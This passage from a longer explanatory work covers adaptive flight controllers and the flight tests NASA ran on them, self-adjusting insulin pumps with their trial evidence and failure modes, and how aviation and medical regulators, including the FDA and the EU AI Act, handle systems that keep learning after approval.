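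Suppose a is −1 and θ has settled at 1 when damage changes a to +1, so that any roll would now speed up by itself. θ* jumps to 3 and V to 2/γ, which means that e can never exceed 2/√γ. That is 2 degrees per second for γ = 1 and 0.2 for γ = 100. Faster learning lowers this limit, but it also makes the error oscillate faster, at about √γ·p radians per second while p is steady. At p = 1, raising γ from 1 to 100 cuts the damping ratio from 1 to 0.1, and the wings rock many times before they settle. The proof holds equally for both values of γ. *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation* (2020) warns more generally that in practice Lyapunov analysis reveals only whether the system is stable in the end.

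### What the designer has to know in advance

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* sets out the conditions behind such proofs. Some fixed setting of the parameters must make the aircraft match the model (the *matching condition*). The designer must know which way the aircraft responds to a command. If the sensors cannot measure the aircraft's full state, the standard proofs also require the designer to know how many stages of lag separate command and response, and they exclude aircraft that first move the wrong way. The unknowns must stay constant or change slowly, and the basic proof allows no outside disturbance. Nussbaum's method removes the need to know the direction of response, but such extensions can rely on high gains that make the system less robust.

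The proof does not require θ to reach θ*. Straight, steady flight provides as little information about θ* as it did about b in the earlier example. Learning requires varied signals, a condition engineers call *persistent excitation*. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a drone from NASA's Learn-to-Fly work that models its own aerodynamics in flight. On one flight, the drone flew a lap at each of three speeds with its learning mode on and programmed test inputs running.

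### How learning goes wrong, and the usual repairs

Suppose the aircraft is flying straight with m = 0, and the gyroscope has random noise n of about 0.1 degrees per second. The measured values of p and e are then both n, so θ′ = γn², which is positive whatever the sign of n. With γ = 1, θ grows by about 0.01 a second, or 36 an hour. In the ideal equations this only adds damping. But with a delay of a tenth of a second between a measurement and the aircraft's response, the loop becomes unstable once θ reaches about 16, which takes roughly 25 minutes.

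The climb in θ is an example of *parameter drift*. The delay is an example of *unmodelled dynamics*, behaviour that the designer's equations leave out, such as lag in the servos or bending of the structure. In the 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues used simulations to show that the two together could make the standard adaptive laws fail. In the toy case, nothing brings θ back down. In other designs, the oscillation supplies the missing information, the parameters recover, the oscillation dies down and the drift begins again. Annaswamy and Fradkov call these episodes bursting, and note that they can occur wherever a system tries to identify and control a process at the same time.

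A *dead zone* stops learning while the error e is small. In the proof, a disturbance v changes V′ to −2e² + e·v, so V can grow only while e is smaller than v/2. If v never exceeds a known limit, a dead zone of half that limit prevents this growth, but the controller never learns from errors inside the zone.

*Projection*, which keeps a parameter within a fixed range as described earlier, would also work here. With an upper bound of 10, the noise could not push θ past 10, which is safely below 16. Annaswamy and Fradkov report proofs that adaptive systems confined in this way can remain bounded despite unmodelled dynamics. Another repair, *leakage*, constantly pulls the parameters back towards a default value, but this also removes some of the correction the controller still needs.

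*L1 adaptive control* takes a different route. It lets the estimate change as fast as the computer allows, but passes the resulting correction through a low-pass filter, which weakens rapid changes. *Adaptive and Efficient Model Predictive Control for Booster Reentry* (2021) uses the simplest such filter:

C(s) = ω/(s + ω)

With the filter's ω set to 10 radians per second, a sudden correction reaches 63% of its size after a tenth of a second, while an oscillation at 100 radians per second is cut to a tenth of its size. The speed of learning then depends on the processor, while the filter determines the margin against instability. Raising ω improves tracking but reduces that margin, and ω must also satisfy a mathematical condition for stability.

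Specialists disagree about how much this helps. In 2014 Petros Ioannou, Annaswamy and several others argued that the filter makes tracking worse, and that the high learning rates used to compensate leave the system less robust to unmodelled dynamics. The method's developers had already tested it in flight. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) describes flights of a small unmanned aircraft with an L1 controller, using Rohrs's example as the benchmark.

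### The F-15 with a locked tail surface

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System ran on a heavily modified F-15. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests of the system with a simulated failure of a stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that supply most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. The flight computer locked the left stabilator at its normal position, or two or four degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching moment and a large unwanted roll.

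The small neural network computed three weighted sums, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, from signals such as the commands and errors in each axis. It had 23 weights in total. Every 0.0125 seconds, the software changed each weight by an amount proportional to the error times the signal that weight multiplied, as in the toy update law, plus a leakage term. The weights had fixed limits. The engineers set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator. The learning software ran on its own processor, while a separate flight-critical processor held the limits and safety monitors.

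Two test pilots flew in formation and scored the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Scores below 4 count as satisfactory, or Level 1. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for fine tracking, which meant holding a precise position. With the failure, the fine-tracking scores were:

| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning (pitch/roll) |
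|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4/7 |
| −2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4/7 |
| −4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4/4 |

Pilot B's two 7s came from *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. Using a model of the aircraft with the weights recorded in flight, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, as intended, but it also distorted the roll response. A second weight, in the roll axis, could have corrected the distortion if it had moved from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5. It didn't move because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

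The dead zone, meant to prevent drift, had therefore blocked the learning that the pilot needed. A smaller one would have let the weight change but might have made the system too sensitive, and the paper gives no rule for choosing the right size.

The pilots were adapting too. Once pilot A had practised with the failure, his score improved from 5 to 3 without the network's help. To hold a steady pitch, the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally. Pitch and roll signals then rose and fell together, which makes it harder for a learning rule to attribute an error to one or the other.

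The learning did help in some cases. For pilot A with the surface at −2 degrees, it made the pitch response quicker and cut the unwanted roll by about 30%, and he remarked on the difference. But with two pilots and so few runs, individual scores are weak evidence. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues describe the F-15 results as promising for damage that destabilised the aircraft, but with little or no benefit for failed control surfaces.

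### Fewer parameters on the F/A-18

NASA next tried a much simpler design, partly because a controller with fewer adjustable parts should be easier to verify. It made the test flights in 2011 on a modified F/A-18. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, compare three versions, each added to the same non-adaptive controller:

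- The simplest had in effect one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. Its roll law was the toy update law above.
- The middle version added a form of leakage and *normalisation*, which slows learning during large movements. In the toy, a tenfold increase in p makes the error oscillate ten times faster, so there is good reason to do this.
- The most complex version added a parameter in each axis for outside disturbances.

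One simulated failure removed 80% of the aircraft's pitch damping. Another reduced its roll damping by 117%, which reversed the damping's sign, as in the toy example where a changes from −1 to +1. All three versions improved the pilots' scores for initially moving into position behind another aircraft. For fine tracking, the benefit was small or inconsistent.

In the most instructive run, which pilot A had to repeat, he was flying close behind another aircraft with the roll failure active and the middle version engaged. The roll parameter had already reached the ideal value for cancelling the failure. Then the other aircraft's wingtip vortex began pushing steadily on one wing, which gave the roll error a constant bias. In a law of the form θ′ = γ·e·p, a constant e makes θ follow whichever way the aircraft is rolling. The parameter first moved back towards zero, which brought the failure back.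 About two seconds later it reached the negative of the ideal value, which doubled the failure, and a severe oscillation began.

The vortex violated the assumption of no outside disturbance. The middle version's leakage and normalisation were meant to prevent excessive adaptation but did not in this case. Hanson and colleagues propose filtering steady signals out of the roll law's inputs, a change that had worked in pitch.

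Tracking error was also a poor guide to what pilots experienced. With the pitch failure, pilot A tracked about as accurately using the middle version as he did in the undamaged aircraft with no adaptation, yet he rated it 5 instead of 2 because of unwanted motions. With no failure, the most complex version was rated 5 for moving into position. Its disturbance parameter kept changing how the aircraft responded to the stick, so the pilot could not predict the response. Since V in the proof contains tracking error and parameter error, it can shrink while the aircraft becomes less pleasant or less safe to fly.

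The same extra parameter helped greatly with another fault, in which every roll command also produced some pitch. *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, reports that with the most complex version, all three pilots gave the faulty aircraft the same fine-tracking scores as the undamaged one. The simpler versions had no parameter for this fault. They reduced the unwanted pitching a little by making the aircraft more sluggish in pitch, then undid the change whenever the pilot commanded pitch. For a locked left stabilator, the scores again showed no clear trend, although the tracking error in roll fell sharply.

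The adaptive method that has come closest to routine use adjusts a single number, a multiplier on the autopilot's overall gain. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes tests of this method, which NASA included in the baseline autopilot design for its Space Launch System rocket. It lowers the gain when it detects an unwanted oscillation, as the MH-96 did, but it also takes account of how well the vehicle is following its commanded attitude.

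### L1 control near the stall

The best-known flights of L1 control took place in 2010 on AirSTAR, NASA's remotely piloted, jet-powered scale model of an airliner. Gregory's *Flight Test of an L1 Adaptive Controller on the NASA AirSTAR* gives the aim as compensating directly for large, uncertain interactions between the axes. In June the model flew beyond the stall, where the airflow has separated from the wing and aerodynamic predictions are poor. The University of Illinois' *March ’10 Deployment* reports that the research pilot judged it "a well controllable aircraft" there. This account comes from the controller's developers, who also describe L1 as the only control law flown past the stall on that model up to then, so there is no other result to compare it with.

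L1 later flew on a piloted aircraft, a Learjet that the company Calspan had modified to imitate other aircraft. After two days of tests above 10,000 feet, the crew made eight touch-and-go landings with the controller engaged, some with simulated failures. Ackerman, Xargay and colleagues evaluated the controller in *Evaluation of an L1 Adaptive Flight Control Law on Calspan’s Variable-Stability Learjet* (2017).

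An aeroplane's stick normally feels different as the aircraft slows down, which warns the pilot that airspeed is falling. *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021) reports that in one set of flight tests, pilots flying with an L1 controller could no longer feel this change, because the controller kept the response constant as intended. They had to spend more time watching their instruments. The paper proposes letting the reference model change with the flight condition, so that the pilot keeps the cue.

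### Freezing most of the network

All these controllers, including the F-15's network, are linear in their adjustable numbers, so doubling a weight doubles its contribution. The cancellation in the proof depends on this linearity. In a deep network, the weights of the inner layers pass through nonlinear functions, which leaves a term in V′ that can be positive. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that most research that includes proofs therefore adjusts only the outer layer, and that very few solutions exist for adjusting the inner ones. They regard guaranteeing good behaviour when a deep network controls a system that then changes unexpectedly as an open problem.

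Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues at Caltech published in 2022, builds on that division. It controls a quadrotor drone in wind, and models the aerodynamic force missing from the ordinary equations as

force = φ(x)·c

where x is the drone's motion and motor commands, φ is a deep network and c is a short list of coefficients. The network represents what different winds have in common, and the coefficients represent the wind of the moment. The team trained φ on 12 minutes of flight data in winds up to 6.1 metres per second. During training, a second network tried to identify the wind condition from φ's output, and φ lost marks whenever it succeeded, which pushed information about the particular wind into c.

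In flight, φ stays frozen and the update law changes only c, using both the tracking error and the error in the predicted force. In a wind tunnel at up to 12.1 metres per second, twice the highest speed in training, the drone followed its path more closely than with several conventional controllers, including L1. Because c enters linearly, a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the error shrinks to within a bound that depends on the noise, how fast the wind changes and how well φ can represent the true force. If damage produces a force outside φ's range, no choice of c will cancel it. The matching condition therefore still applies, but the trained network determines which forces can be matched.

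Drone researchers have since tried both more and less learning in flight. In *Learning on the Fly* (2025), Pan, Xing and colleagues retrain a drone's control network during operation, using a simulator that they keep correcting from flight data. They report adaptation to new disturbances within about five seconds. In *RAPTOR* (2025), Eschmann, Albani and Loianno use a network with only 2,084 parameters, all frozen, which adjusts to each drone using an internal memory of recent motion. They flew it on ten quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Neither method has a Lyapunov proof like Neural-Fly's.

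### Handing over to a simpler controller

A *run-time monitor* protects the aircraft without relying on any proof about the learning part. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple, thoroughly checked one stands by. Engineers first work out a *recovery region*, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always keep the aircraft safe. They often describe this region as all states where a Lyapunov function V is below some value. At each step the monitor calculates whether the aircraft could leave the region before the next check. If it could, the simple controller takes over.

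ASTM F3269, an industry standard first issued in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and revised in 2021, describes a general version of this arrangement. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function have to meet the full safety requirement, but the complex function does not, because the other parts limit what it can do.

Safety depends on when the monitor switches to the fallback. A drone flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second, with a fallback that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop. If the switch takes half a second, and the faulty controller accelerates at 5 metres per second squared in the meantime, the drone covers 5.6 metres, reaches 12.5 metres per second and needs another 15.6 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore start the switch when the wall is at least just over 21 metres away. A more cautious rule would switch earlier, but it would also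 take control away from the complex controller in many situations it could have handled.

If damage has halved the braking and the monitor still switches at 21 metres, the drone will hit the wall at nearly 9 metres per second. This is a particular problem for adaptive control, because designers want it mainly for damaged aircraft, and a recovery region calculated for a healthy aircraft is wrong for a damaged one. The monitor can use a smaller region that allows for damage, but it will then interrupt the adaptive controller more often.

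NASA dealt with this on the F/A-18 by flying at 240 knots and 25,000 feet, where no unexpected combination of control-surface movements could overload the structure and the pilot had enough height to recover from a loss of control. An airliner cannot choose its speed and altitude this way when landing.

### What the regulators will consider

Schaefer and colleagues noted in 2011, citing a 2008 paper, that the FAA had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft. They blamed large gaps in the certification process and the amount of testing needed to show that such a controller behaves properly in every situation.

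Later guidance on machine learning deals mainly with systems that have stopped learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers models trained offline and frozen at the time of approval, and excludes learning in service. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, set the same limits for the first issue of their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

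The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which changes during operation. A developer can assess a learned system as one version and treat retraining as a new version. Evidence gathered before release may no longer apply to a learning system once it has changed, so assurance would have to continue in service. None of these documents bans learning systems, but they don't give manufacturers a worked-out route to approval. In aviation, new weights for an approved system count as a design change, whereas medical regulators have begun to approve some such changes in advance.

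The distinction between frozen and learning systems does not match the engineering risk very well. Taken literally, it would allow RAPTOR's network, whose behaviour adapts to each drone although its weights never change, and exclude Neural-Fly, which changes only a few coefficients and has a proof of stability. It also leaves the status of older adaptive controllers unclear. Their gains change in flight, just as a learning network's parameters do, but engineers would usually certify them as conventional control software, under rules written long before the guidance on machine learning.

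## Insulin pumps that adjust their own dosing, and rules for approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have gone further than aviation authorities in approving machines that keep changing after release. In May 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the software of the iLet, an insulin pump that estimates how much insulin its wearer needs and keeps revising that estimate. The clearance documents, FDA (2023), describe the aim as "lifelong adaptive learning".

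People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. With too little insulin, blood glucose rises, and a severe shortage leads to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can end in a seizure or loss of consciousness. Many people with the condition calculate several doses a day themselves.

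An automated system takes over some or all of that arithmetic. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, an algorithm turns the readings into a dose, and a pump delivers the dose under the skin. This is a feedback loop like the autopilot's, but much slower. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024), the manufacturer's guide for clinicians, assumes that insulin peaks in the blood 65 minutes after delivery. A controller that ignored this delay would keep giving insulin for the same high glucose before the first dose had taken effect. The iLet's running state estimate therefore includes the insulin still to act.

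The pump also can't remove insulin it has already delivered. When glucose falls, the pump can only stop delivering more, and the wearer has to eat sugar.

### What the iLet adjusts

The iLet starts from body weight alone. According to *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems*, it initially assumes a need of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram per day, or 36 units for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. Three algorithms then adapt separately:

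- The basal algorithm supplies background insulin. It stores a baseline dose for each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day and revises these doses continually, using the previous 24 hours of glucose readings. The current reading and its trend then move each dose up or down.
- The correction algorithm adds insulin when glucose is well above target or rising fast. Its "aggressiveness", which is a gain, goes up or down with the wearer's apparent need.
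- The meal algorithm keeps separate doses for breakfast, lunch and dinner. The wearer announces a meal as "usual", "more" or "less", and the last two give 150% and 50% of the usual dose. The algorithm looks at all the meal and correction insulin it delivered in the four hours after earlier meals of that type, and aims to supply 75% of that amount up front.

Suppose lunch needs 8 units over four hours. The usual lunch dose settles at 6 units, and corrections supply the other 2. The wearer can't enter a dose or edit the learned numbers. The only adjustable setting is the glucose target, which can be 110, 120 or 130 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

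The limits are fixed. The basal rate can't exceed 0.045 units per kilogram per hour, which is 2.7 units an hour for the 60-kilogram wearer. A meal dose can't exceed 24 units. When the sensor is working, basal and correction insulin together can't exceed 3 units in any five-minute step.

Even with the limit of 3 units per step, twelve steps would deliver 36 units in an hour, which is as much as the iLet first assumes this wearer needs in a day. As with the repeated MCAS commands, a cap on each step does not cap the total. In normal use, the iLet limits doses mainly through its estimate of insulin still to act, and it also blocks corrections for an hour after a reading below 60. But both safeguards depend on information inside the control loop.

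Wearers can also mislead the meal algorithm by misreporting the size of a meal. Someone whose glucose is low before lunch might announce a usual lunch as "less" to get less insulin. The iLet then gives 3 units instead of 6, glucose rises, and corrections supply the other 5 units the meal needs. If the announcement were accurate, these doses would mean that a "less" lunch needs 8 units, so a usual one needs 16 and should start with 12. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Educational Resource Guide* warns against this because the meal dose may adapt upwards and cause hypoglycaemia later.

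### Omnipod 5 and a limit that moves

Insulet's Omnipod 5 adapts less often and relies mainly on one number, its estimate of the wearer's total daily insulin. Its pump is a disposable Pod that sticks to the skin and lasts up to three days. According to Omnipod's description of the algorithm, the software revises the estimate at each Pod change. It treats about half of the total as background need, which sets a baseline called the Adaptive Rate. Every five minutes, it delivers between zero and four times that rate. The wearer still requests insulin for meals.

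For someone who uses 50 units a day, the Adaptive Rate is 25 units a day, or just over 1 unit an hour, and the ceiling is about 4.2 units an hour. The software has no history for the first Pod, so it starts from the basal rates that the wearer and clinician programmed and limits its maximum delivery. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports that adaptation generally settles after two or three Pod changes, or six to nine days.

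The software estimates the wearer's insulin needs from the insulin they received, including what it delivered automatically. If automated delivery rises from 25 to 35 units a day while meal doses stay at 25, the daily total rises to 60. The Adaptive Rate then moves towards 30 units a day and the ceiling towards 5 units an hour. A long enough run of wrong deliveries can therefore raise the ceiling, so it is not an authority limit.

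The estimate is an average that gives most weight to the last four or five Pods, according to Omnipod's advice for clinicians, so one bad Pod has a limited effect. The software may also underestimate how much background insulin a wearer needs if they often skip mealtime insulin, because this lowers the recorded total.

### The 2022 trial

The main evidence for the iLet comes from a randomised trial at 16 US centres, reported by Russell, Beck and Damiano (2022) in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*. Of the 326 participants, aged 6 to 79, 219 used the iLet for 13 weeks. The other 107 kept their usual method of taking insulin and used a continuous glucose sensor. The comparison was fairly demanding, since 30% of this group already had pumps that partly automated their dosing.

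The main outcome was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average blood glucose over the previous two to three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% in the iLet group and stayed at 7.7% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 0.6. People with the iLet also spent 2.6 more hours a day with their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The benefit appeared within the first four weeks and held steady.

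The results on severe hypoglycaemia, meaning episodes in which the person needed someone else's help, are less clear. There were 10 episodes among iLet users and 3 in the comparison group, or 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years. The difference was not statistically significant, but 13 episodes are too few to rule out a real one. A rough calculation from the counts puts the iLet rate between about half and about six times the comparison group's. The sensor data are more reassuring, as median time below 54 mg/dL was almost the same in the two groups, at 0.3% and 0.2%.

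The iLet group had 214 reports of high glucose, and the comparison group had 2. Nearly all came from failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle assembly that carries insulin into the body. The protocol counted such failures as adverse events only in the iLet group, so the two totals can't be compared. Two children needed extra long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high even when the iLet delivered the maximum allowed by its overdose limits, which were too tight for them.

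FDA's summary covers a larger group of 440 participants, including adults who used a faster-acting insulin with the iLet. It reports two cases of ketoacidosis after infusion-set failures. Russell and colleagues reported none among their 326 participants, which suggests that both cases occurred among the additional participants. Beta Bionics supplied the devices and part of the funding, and two of the investigators were its employees and shareholders. A non-profit research centre handled the randomisation and analysis.

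The main Omnipod 5 trial had no comparison group. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes 240 people who spent two weeks on their usual treatment and then 13 weeks on the system. Average HbA1c fell from 7.67% to 6.99% in children and from 7.16% to 6.78% in older participants. Some of that improvement may have come from the extra attention people get in a trial. Three participants had severe hypoglycaemia, which the investigators did not attribute to the device.

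### Evidence since then

Later trials have extended automated dosing to more people, but the ones reviewed here ran no longer than the first. Omnipod cites a 2025 trial by Pasquel and colleagues in 305 adults with type 2 diabetes, again without a comparison group. Over 13 weeks, the share of time that participants' glucose was above 180 mg/dL fell from 54% to 34%, and the share below 70 mg/dL stayed at 0.2%. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a meta-analysis, finds that HbA1c fell more with the iLet than with standard care, also at 13 weeks.

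Records from ordinary use cover far more people. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review, describes an analysis of more than 100,000 users of Medtronic's 780G, another adaptive pump. On average, their glucose was in range 72% of the time and below it 2% of the time. The review found no published data of this kind for the iLet.

Such records need careful interpretation because the users are self-selected. A 2026 analysis that Omnipod cites found that, with the best settings, users' glucose was in range over 80% of the time. It included only people who kept the system in automated mode at least 90% of the time, and those with type 1 diabetes also had to take at least five doses a day for meals or corrections. People that attentive would probably do well on many systems.

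### What a trial of an adapting device tests

By the end of the 2022 trial, the iLets had produced 219 different sets of doses, all of which would have kept changing afterwards. Russell and colleagues tested the *adaptation rule*, the fixed procedure that turns a wearer's history into doses, in a sample of the people who might use it. No clinician approved the individual sets. The FDA could clear the iLet on the basis of this test because the rule stays the same while the doses change.

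A trial doesn't need equations describing the system under control, as a stability proof for an adaptive autopilot does. It also includes the effects of failed infusion sets and mistaken meal announcements, which a proof would leave out. But it covers only the people and weeks it sampled. If the rule led to dangerous doses in one wearer in 1,000, a group of 219 would have about an 80% chance of including none of those wearers.

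Thirteen weeks is also short for a device that people may wear for years. A child will go through puberty, and adults may become pregnant or start new medicines. The rule is designed to adjust to changes in insulin need, so it may work well through all of these, but the trial gives little direct evidence of how well.

### A sensor that reads high for days

A medicine can cause false sensor readings for as long as a person takes it. The FDA warns people who take hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, not to use Omnipod 5's automated dosing. The drug can make the sensor read too high, and the resulting excess insulin can cause severe hypoglycaemia.

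Suppose an iLet wearer's sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high for five days. As in the toy example, the controller brings the reading to a target of 120 mg/dL, but the wearer's true glucose is 80 mg/dL.

The alarms are off by the same amount. The iLet's low-glucose alert sounds when the sensor reads below 75, which now means a true value below 35, and the urgent alert at 54 corresponds to a true value of 14. A person could lose consciousness before either alert sounded. A fixed-dose controller with the same sensor and alarms would also have these problems.

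When a glucose sensor reads too high, the iLet's adaptation can add to the excess insulin. In the first day or two, readings after lunch stay above target for longer, and corrections might come to 4 units instead of 2. The four-hour total then rises from 8 units to 10. The iLet aims to give 75% of that total at the meal, which is now 7.5 units, so it starts to raise the lunch dose from 6. If the sensor error is constant, the dose should eventually stop rising, because the extra insulin lowers true glucose until the reading reaches its target. But the wearer may feel ill and eat sugar. The reading then rises, the iLet doses for the sugar, and the wearer appears from its records to need still more insulin.

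Beta Bionics built in a check that catches only some of this. The meal algorithm learns from a meal only if the readings at the start and four hours later are no higher than 200, at the usual target. The check is meant to stop learning when an infusion set has failed. If true glucose is 110, an error of 100 gives a reading of 210 and blocks the update, but an error of 40 gives 150 and lets it through. The smaller error can therefore corrupt the meal doses more. The other two algorithms adapt separately and don't depend on this check.

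When the wearer replaces the sensor, the readings are immediately correct, but the learned doses are still wrong. The basal algorithm can react within minutes by suspending delivery, but the meal algorithm gives its dose regardless of the current glucose level. If the lunch dose had reached 9 units, the wearer would get 1 unit more than needed for the meal. With half of the 36 daily units given as background insulin, a four-hour suspension would withhold 3 units, enough to offset the excess, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent low blood glucose.

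Removing the sensor does not fix the problem either. Without a sensor, the iLet uses basal doses that it saved over the last seven days of readings, and in this case five of those days were bad. After 20 minutes without sensor data, Omnipod 5 instead delivers no more than the basal rates that a person programmed. Those rates may be out of date, but they were not based on the faulty sensor's readings. The simple standby controller in the Simplex design follows the same principle.

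A fingerstick test gives outside information that the loop lacks, and Beta Bionics tells wearers to do one whenever their symptoms don't match the display. A factory reset undoes what the iLet has learned by deleting the learned doses and starting again from body weight. This removes good learning along with bad, so the wearer returns to the cautious doses of the first day rather than to the doses that worked last week.

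### Approving a change before anyone makes it

Manufacturers also want to change the rules their devices follow. For instance, Insulet added a glucose target of 100 mg/dL to Omnipod 5, lower than the previous minimum of 110. It also altered the algorithm so that users would stay in automated mode during long periods of high glucose. Patient Care Online reports that these changes needed FDA clearance.

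Insulet supported the new target without repeating the kind of clinical trial it had run for the original. According to Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of FDA clearances, the company used records from 32,332 users to check a simulation of how people respond to the system. In the simulation, lowering the target from 110 to 100 increased time in range by 2.5 percentage points and time below 70 by 0.4 points, or about six minutes a day. The increase in time below 70 was far less than the 2 points the test allowed, although that limit was generous, since participants in the original trial spent a median of only 1.1% to 1.5% of their time below 70.

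A *predetermined change control plan* moves the regulator's review to an earlier point. The manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. The agency published final guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024, announced in FDA (2024), and issued the current edition the following August. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts. Insulet's new target went through a clearance of its own, but it is a convenient example of what each part would contain:

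1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes. Here it would say that the company may add a target of 100 mg/dL and leave everything else alone.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and release the change, including what counts as a pass. It might require a simulation checked against a stated number of users, and forbid release if predicted time below 70 rises by more than a fixed amount.
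3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, such as more time in range against more lows, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

If the company later makes the change exactly as the plan describes, it needs no further authorisation, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. The pass mark matters most because, once the FDA has accepted it, the company does the testing and decides whether the result meets it. In the example, a margin as loose as 2 points would let through changes that a reviewer might have questioned.

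The guidance also separates changes that a manufacturer makes to all devices from changes that vary by device, for example to suit one hospital or patient. A uniform change can be tested once, as a new version. Local changes may put thousands of versions in use, so testing under the protocol has to cover the procedure that produces them. Russell and colleagues faced the same task with the iLet, although the FDA cleared its adaptation as part of how the device works, not as a future modification.

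An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software, highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for later modifications.

### The EU AI Act on systems that continue to learn

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption and, unlike the aviation guidance, explicitly allows for learning in service. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements and, for some products, involves an outside body. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

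Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. An unplanned bug fix that does neither is not a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) also excludes changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

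The iLet is sold only in the United States, but it illustrates how the test would work. A rise in the lunch dose from 6 units to 9 would not trigger a new assessment, because it is a planned kind of change within planned limits. That is sensible when the wearer has grown or become less active. The same rule would apply if a faulty sensor had caused the increase, because the definition depends on whether the provider planned for the change, not on whether the data behind it were sound.

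Article 15(4) deals with part of that problem. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". The Act calls these feedback loops, a narrower meaning than engineers give the term. Omnipod 5's estimate of daily need closely fits the description because the software learns partly from its own deliveries. Its slow average and restrained dosing on the first Pod are the kind of mitigation the article requires, as is the iLet's exclusion of meals with very high readings from its learning.

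These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a category in which the original Act included medical devices. The Act may not cover some adaptive controllers at all, because it applies only to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and it is debatable whether a conventional control algorithm with a few adjustable gains does that.

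### Changes that nobody planned

One objection to both schemes is that they work only for changes that someone foresaw, and dangerous changes are often unexpected. For example, a plan written in 2025 can't include a fix for a fault that appears in 2027.

Regulators send unforeseen changes back to ordinary review. The FDA's exemption covers only the changes specified in the plan, and one of the EU's conditions for a new assessment is that the change was not foreseen. This narrowness seems deliberate. If a plan permitted any improvement the manufacturer later thought of, the FDA would have nothing specific to test and would in effect be trusting the company.

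Approving planned changes in advance and reviewing others separately works well for changes that a manufacturer chooses to make, although an urgent repair may have to wait for a review that a planned improvement can skip. It works less well when an adaptive device learns something harmful while following its approved rule exactly, because the manufacturer has changed nothing and so has nothing to submit for review.

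Regulators then depend on reports from the field. In its clearance letter, the FDA reminds Beta Bionics of its duty to report adverse events, but one wearer's hypoglycaemia could have many causes, and it would be easy to miss that a faulty sensor had affected the learned doses. To be cleared, the iLet also had to keep a timestamped log of its state, its settings and what the wearer entered. With that log and a few fingerstick results from the same days, an investigator would have a reasonable chance of telling whether the wearer's needs had changed or the iLet had learned from bad readings.

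## Self-driving cars: what changes on the road and what changes in the next release

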